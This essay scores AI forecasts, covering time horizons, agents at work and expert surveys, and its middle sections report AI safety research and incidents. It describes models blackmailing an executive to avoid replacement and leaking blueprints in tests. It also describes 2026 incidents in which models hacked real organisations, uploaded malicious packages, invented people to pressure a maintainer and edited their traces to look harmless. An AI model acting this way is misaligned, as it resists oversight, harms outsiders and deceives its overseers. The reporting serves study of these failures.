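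The algebra is correct, but it assumes that e stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

Correction makes the biggest difference. As *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains, an earlier mistake is part of the text from which a model calculates its next token, so the model can notice it. An agent also sees error messages from the programs it runs. If it repairs a share r of its mistakes, the formula becomes

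P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If the error rate e is still 1% per step, an agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and one that repairs 99% completes them 90% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the same point about models paired with a program that checks their output. Miranda writes that if these models can recover from mistakes, the algebra in LeCun's argument is still correct, but the argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run".

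The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is an extreme example. If each line were one step and any error ruined the whole proof, Claude would need an error rate of about one in 25 million to have an even chance of success. Claude didn't have to be that accurate, because a proof checker could reject a faulty line and Claude could try again.

### How METR measures time horizons

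The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes them several times faster than the person does.

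METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The professionals have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and a colleague who knows the project might need much less.

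These are some of METR's results for leading models:

| Model | First reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, but growth has since sped up. *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for models released after 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update. In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. If the 3.6-month rate continues, models will reach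 a horizon of two working weeks in the spring of 2027.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

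Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate how long the rest take. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some successes also turned out to be cheating. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed. METR has since added longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

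### Which part of LeCun's argument held

In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P = 2^(−t/T).

Setting P to 80% gives t = 0.32T, so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

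GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than Ord's constant failure rate predicts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's estimates that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on tasks lasting 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks lasting 25 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% chance at 44 minutes. GPT-5 also does better on long tasks in METR's fitted curve than in Ord's model, with about a 24% chance on a nine-hour task compared with 6%. That difference is less certain, because it depends on the type of curve METR chose.

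METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were an independent, random slip, all six attempts at such a task would have the same result only about 3% to 7% of the time. So most of its failures came from particular tasks it couldn't do, and another attempt wouldn't have helped.

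LeCun was right that success falls as tasks get longer and that high reliability is possible only on much shorter ones. This would happen even without random slips, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to meet something it can't do. But e hasn't stayed fixed. On Ord's model, the increase from o3's 1.8 hours to about 40 hours means the failure rate per minute fell about 22-fold in 19 months. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, and his argument points to a serious obstacle only if e falls slowly.

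His claim that the problem was "not fixable" was therefore wrong for software tasks of up to about a working week. The models METR tested still produce one token at a time, although he could argue that reinforcement learning and tools amount to a major redesign.

### Altman and Amodei on agents at work

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that that year we "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The verdict is "cannot be scored", because "may" allows either outcome and he didn't say how large a change would be material. Some companies were using coding agents by the end of 2025.

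OpenAI's own data suggests that the change came later. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report OpenAI published in September, says that the typical researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. If Altman's statement counts as a forecast about companies like his, it came true several months late.

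*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Dario Amodei's claim from March 2025 that in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant, but the natural reading is the software industry's.

The claim was wrong about the industry as a whole. If the typical OpenAI researcher was still using agents only modestly four months after the deadline, agents were hardly writing 90% of the code at ordinary companies. The claim did come true at Anthropic, but late. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). That month ended 18 months after his claim, though Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. The figure also comes from a company that makes the model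 and employs people unusually good at using it.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day by hand and an agent then adds 900. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmers write as much as before. The same filing reported that code contributed per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. If Claude's share were exactly 90%, the tenth it didn't write would be over 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. Much of the new code may also be experiments or tests that nobody would have paid a person to write.

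Todd suggests as a rule that whatever AI company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The rule fits Amodei's claim very closely if he meant Anthropic, but it is of little use for the wider industry, where new tools spread more slowly.

Another forecast from 2025 shows why optimists should state a success rate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. He was right at 50% reliability, since Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, but probably wrong at 80%, where the time horizon had reached only three hours by April. Most members of one forecasting panel hadn't expected the 80% horizon to reach even three hours before the end of the year.

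### Marcus and Karpathy

Gary Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype agents all year but that agents would remain far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses. He was right. That summer GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of only 25 minutes, even on tidy software tasks, meaning that it failed about a fifth of tasks that take people 25 minutes. "Far from reliable" is a loose phrase, but few fair readers would call that failure rate close to reliable.

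Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and said he "wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved". *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as correct and concludes that AI could perhaps pass one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension.

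This was a fairly safe prediction. Several of the tasks require work of the highest human standard, such as a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize, so many people who disagree with Marcus about AI would have predicted the same. But it was much more accurate than Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year. The bet is still open. One of its tasks is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and the results of autumn 2026 suggest that models can now do much of this.

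Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer forecast in October 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the remaining problems were "tractable" but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". He was estimating when an agent could do a job like an employee or an intern, which would require it to remember what it learned and use a computer as well as a person does. People often repeated this as a claim that useful agents were ten years away, but he said in the same interview that he already used coding agents every day and found them impressive.

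Three months later Karpathy said he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November, with some help from autocomplete, to leaving about 80% of it to agents by December. Anyone who had taken his forecast to mean that agents would stay marginal for years was wrong within weeks, but the forecast itself is open until 2035, and he can be surprised by coding agents without giving it up.

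### Cotra's list

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are easier to score than most because she wrote them to be scored. In Planned Obsolescence, she named five tasks she expected AI to manage by 31 December 2026 and five she expected it would still fail. She was about 80% confident in each forecast, so she expected to get about four out of five right in each group.

| Field | Expected AI to manage | Expected AI still to fail |
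|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win *Slay the Spire 2*, a new game, about as often as a top player |
| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 guests | A wedding for 100 guests |
| Film | A fairly coherent four-minute video | A film of over ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from festival entries |
| Designing games | Two hours of play, as good as the worst visual novels on sale | Ten hours of play, as good as an admired text adventure |
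| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | A paper fit for a top journal or conference |

Each row has an easier and a harder task from the same field, so the results will show roughly how far AI has got in that field. Cotra also ruled out some common loopholes. The model can't have special training for the game it plays, and its computing can cost only about as much as a person would charge for the job. Where nobody runs a direct test, she will rely on friends who know the models well, so some verdicts will be matters of opinion, though she said so in advance.

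Most of the predictions on her list are still open for a few more weeks. She was right about the Olympiad problem, because two Chinese companies' systems got full marks at the contest, as AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" (July 2026). She has conceded her prediction about a mathematics paper, though with some doubt. If her 80% estimates are well calibrated and independent, she has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right in any given group of five, so one bad group would be only weak evidence of poor calibration.

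She forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached 4.8. She published a correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. By November, METR's figure was about a working week. Her original forecast was too low, but the revised one now looks too high. In her forecasts for 2025, she had also overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

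Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. This hasn't happened, although AI has sped up research a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates from METR's findings that AI may now let Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast, but this is with those researchers still employed. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial advance on tasks whose results a program can check, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

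### What agents still failed at in late 2026

Under either Ord's model or a curve shaped like the one METR fitted for GPT-5, an AI model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours should complete a three-hour task about 90% of the time. Agents did much worse on real work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

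Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs a finished model for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers nevertheless spent up to $23,000 a day on agents. An agent that fails three times out of four can still be worth using if somebody can quickly tell which attempt worked.

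These percentages are rough, because OpenAI's September analysis used another AI system to judge success and left out cases with an unclear outcome. The analysis also shows how much people still contributed. Over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

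In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's, and that the AI 2027 scenario is off by more than 100 times. His METR figures are partly extrapolated from other benchmarks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people, since a task that takes an experienced OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer days. The rest probably comes from the tasks, since real work often has unclear instructions and depends on other people's code. METR has found that agents do worse when tasks are messy or when a person judges the whole result.

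Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so it is risky to let them check themselves. The grades reflect one small organisation's standards, but the tasks were work that people needed done.

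METR found similar weaknesses. In June METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in hard tasks, and that it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

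These failures differ from the ones in LeCun's formula because an agent that measures the wrong thing can carry out the next 1,000 steps perfectly and still produce a useless result. They are also harder to train away. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer within seconds. No existing program can tell whether a new research direction is good, and a company may have to wait months to find out.

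## 2015 to 2026: claims that models would not act against people's wishes

Once an agent can work alone for hours, it matters whether it stays within the limits people set. Long before such agents existed, several leading researchers said that machines turning on people was a remote worry, or that machines would have no reason to do it. Others predicted that almost any machine with a goal would have a reason to turn on people. Neither side had much evidence until 2025, when developers began publishing tests of capable agents.

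### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison, between AI turning evil and overpopulation on Mars. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he didn't work on preventing the first for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything productive about that yet. AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", he said, but he didn't know.

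Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reports that he accepted robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about, and that he didn't mind other people forming committees to study the problem as long as he didn't have to join one. His claim was about timing and how researchers should spend their time, not about whether machines could ever turn on people.

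*2023 in AI predictions* lists the numbers he gave that year. In what he called a hypothetical calculation, AI could wipe out humanity in the next 100 years only if three things happened. A leading system would have to choose a goal that involved doing so (less than 1 in 1,000), other AI systems would have to fail to notice or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the leading system would have to obtain the means, such as nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these gives a probability of less than 1 in 10 million.

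### The coffee robot

In September 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun argued in the Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* that machines would not seek power at all. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, but that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they argued, whereas AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct" and can serve whatever goals people set. They added that even if armies of intelligent robots fought a world war, "the robots will remain under our command".

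Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought this missed the point. He had already told an interviewer that a robot sent for coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, he and Russell argued about it, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

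Russell gave a toy example in which a robot's only reward is 1 for delivering coffee. A person will switch the robot off first with probability p, unless it presses a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − p if it doesn't, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

LeCun replied that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out "safeguard terms", and he compared doing so to building a car without brakes. In the toy example, a safeguard term is a penalty c for pressing the button, which changes the reward for pressing to 1 − c. The robot then gains by pressing only if p is greater than c. Since p can't exceed 1, the robot never gains by pressing if the penalty is at least 1.

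His fix works for that button, but the robot could also lock the door, hide or talk the person out of pressing it, and each of these would need its own penalty. Zador unintentionally gave another example when he argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best option, since it could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Among other replies, LeCun said that people could correct a machine's objectives as problems appeared and build specialised machines to stop a rogue one.

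Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the main disagreement was over whether people could make a machine's objectives match what they want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not. He also pointed out that people "can easily do stupid things", whereas LeCun had more or less assumed they wouldn't.

Neither side gave a deadline, but their arguments lead to different predictions about how models will behave. If Zador and LeCun are right, a model whose developers never gave it a drive to survive should accept being replaced. If Russell is right, even that model should resist when replacement would get in the way of its goal, though it should accept a successor that would pursue the same goal better.

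### Pressman's forecast

Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably act as people intend, within the limits they set. In October 2023, John David Pressman gave an 80% chance that within six to twelve months most parties would consider the alignment problem "largely solved or on track to being solved". He expected arguments about AI risk to shift to competition and misuse.

Pressman's forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading of the vague phrase "most parties". In 2025 Anthropic was still reporting that safety training did not reliably prevent serious misbehaviour, and in September 2026 it called the subject "unsettled science". Pressman gave his forecast a probability of 80%, so his Brier score is 0.64. *2023 in AI predictions* also includes another writer's alarmed forecast that the hard part of alignment would "hit us like a train" within three to 12 months. That deadline passed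 in March 2024, and the writer conceded the mistake.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a situation close to the one Russell had described. Each model acted as an agent that read and sent email for an invented company. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the agent's instructions were to promote American interests, while the company and the replacement model had a more global outlook. Anthropic ran this version 100 times for each model, and varied the conditions to separate the effects of the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. In another scenario, the agent could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal, and it received a guarantee by email that it would not be replaced.

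| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflicting goals | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single one by Llama 4 Maverick.

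GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly as Russell's argument predicts. It usually resisted a replacement that would work against its goal, but never one with the same priorities. Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain, because it blackmailed Kyle 86% of the time even when the emails described the new system as a better version with identical priorities. An agent that cared only about its task should have welcomed such a replacement. In some runs models distrusted the description of the new system, and in others they asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

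Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution may have overlooked a simpler source of self-preserving behaviour. Language models did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people who did, and that text contains many characters who fight to stay alive. A model could learn to act like them without anyone intending it.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail somebody at work, because Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. It also removed the honest alternatives by making the other directors unreachable and implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. When models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they tended to choose it. Anthropic knew of no case of a model blackmailing anyone outside tests.

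The tests are more informative about safeguards. When Anthropic added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leak rate from 96% to 75%. Changing the model's goal had a larger effect. In the version without a threat, Opus 4 leaked the blueprints 84% of the time when its goal was individual autonomy, but 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. LeCun was right that a better objective can remove most of the problem, but plain prohibitions, the closest equivalent in these tests to his brakes, often failed.

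### Real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It later found a fourth case, from January, and found no others as serious when it searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September.

In all four cases, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had left access open by mistake. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

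Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, but one leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outside accounts because it had decided it was on a complete copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

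The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more troubling case that same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, this time with internet access deliberately left on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

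AISI described several causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Whether the models thought it was real

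If a model attacks a real company because it sincerely believes the company is fictional, it has misjudged its surroundings, and better isolation would fix most of the problem. In July, Anthropic mostly interpreted its own incidents this way because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

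Several experiments changed Anthropic's mind. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. It stopped taking that route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet.

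Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it carry on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Momentum seems to have contributed, since the model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

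AISI's own experiments support the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model often attacked people even when it said, if asked directly, that this would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less often. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement of this kind worked, but the two tests used different scenarios and wording. Both were also simulations, so a model that doubted the statement would have been correct.

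The same difficulty affects the encouraging results for newer models. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests more often. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), however, OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than its two predecessors.

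It isn't clear whether models behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. But the newer models in the PyPI replay did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. A model might behave well in a test because it expects to be judged, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Evaluators can't correct for a model's awareness of a test without knowing which effect it has.

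### Recklessness or a will to survive

None of the 2026 incidents shows a model trying to ensure its own survival. Nobody was threatening to switch the models off, and some of them tried to end the task themselves, the opposite of what a survival drive would produce. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts at concealment. After discovering the attack on the software project, AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. No agent had tried to attack the institute's own systems.

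The AISI incident did involve deception, though. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic's reassuring findings about concealment and coordination therefore apply to its own four cases but not to this one.

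These incidents fit well with Russell's broader argument, which had been that harm needs no hatred or desire for power, only a task and something in the way. Mythos 5 needed an email account to upload its package, and signing up for one required a phone number, so at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Acquiring money is a standard example of an instrumental goal, and here it arose in an exercise that had nothing to do with money.

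The implications for ordinary use are much less clear. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the models in these incidents lacked. In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But the worst incidents happened in organisations that specialise in testing AI, and the people involved did not foresee them. LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. The testers had a sensible reason for deliberately removing the safeguards, which was to find out how capable the models were.

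### Verdicts on the two sides

Ng's comparison with Mars cannot be judged right or wrong, because he didn't define "evil" and said he didn't know when it might happen. His practical advice now looks wrong, because by 2026 researchers had found plenty of productive work to do, and Anthropic reported that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test kept separate from that training. His estimate of 1 in 10 million remains open until 2123. Its weakest step may be the 1% chance that other AI systems miss a rogue one, since Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although others would have caught it.

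Zador and LeCun were wrong that a machine will not try to preserve itself unless somebody builds in the drive. Nobody told Opus 4 to value its own survival, and it still resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The setting was contrived, but their argument covered all machines without an evolutionary past, so one counterexample is enough. LeCun's claim that simple safeguards would easily prevent such behaviour is also wrong for today's language models. He could reply that he meant machines with an explicit objective that engineers can edit, a design he still advocates. Whether his claim holds for those machines is still an open question.

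Russell was right that self-preservation can appear without anyone programming it. If he meant literally that a machine will have it whatever its goal, he was wrong, because GPT-4o usually accepted its replacement and Llama 4 Maverick always did under the original prompt. One could exclude these models on the grounds that they pursued their goals too weakly, but that could make the claim true by definition.

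The claim that machines will remain under our command is still unresolved. In the 2026 incidents, staff could stop every agent once they noticed what it was doing. Staff at AISI noticed three days after the behaviour began, because of a general security alert about unusual network traffic.

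## 2016 to 2026: how groups of experts scored

Most of the claims so far come from individuals, and people collected them because they were memorable. Surveys and tournaments include every forecast, so they are a better guide to whether such errors are typical. On this evidence, AI researchers have mostly underestimated models since 2022, and skilled forecasters from outside the field have often underestimated them more.

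### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Many respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task was feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

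Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers in February 2023. It judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, while the answers had implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, called this accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six tasks fell sooner than the median date and six later. The researchers had been 90% sure of only one thing that didn't happen, which was that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. They had also expected a good school history essay in 2023, and Alexander thought AI managed one that year. (Rethink Priorities had decided in February that it had not.)

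The score of 0.21 is only slightly better than that of a forecast that treated every task alike. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have said 28% for every task and scored about 0.22. So the researchers were right about the overall pace but had little useful knowledge of which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

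Scoring in 2023 also couldn't count much against forecasts with distant dates. The same researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, about 40 years after the 2026 results.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers, few of whom had taken part before. Alexander found nine tasks that AI managed earlier than the researchers' median date and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early. AI had already done some of these tasks before the survey. For example, an AI beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

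Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT was the first to manage. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the median forecasts had put those tasks four to ten years away. The judges were arguably generous, since one of the tasks was to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, and early ChatGPT made many mistakes. Even a stricter judge would probably have accepted some of the five well before the predicted dates.

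Alexander suspects that the 2016 survey succeeded partly by luck. People who don't know when something will happen may pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, and the same number sounds just as reasonable six years later. Someone who always says "in about seven years" will be right if asked seven years before the event, but far off if asked a few months before it. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years.

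The third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. The estimate had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved 13 years in a little over a year, after ChatGPT came out.

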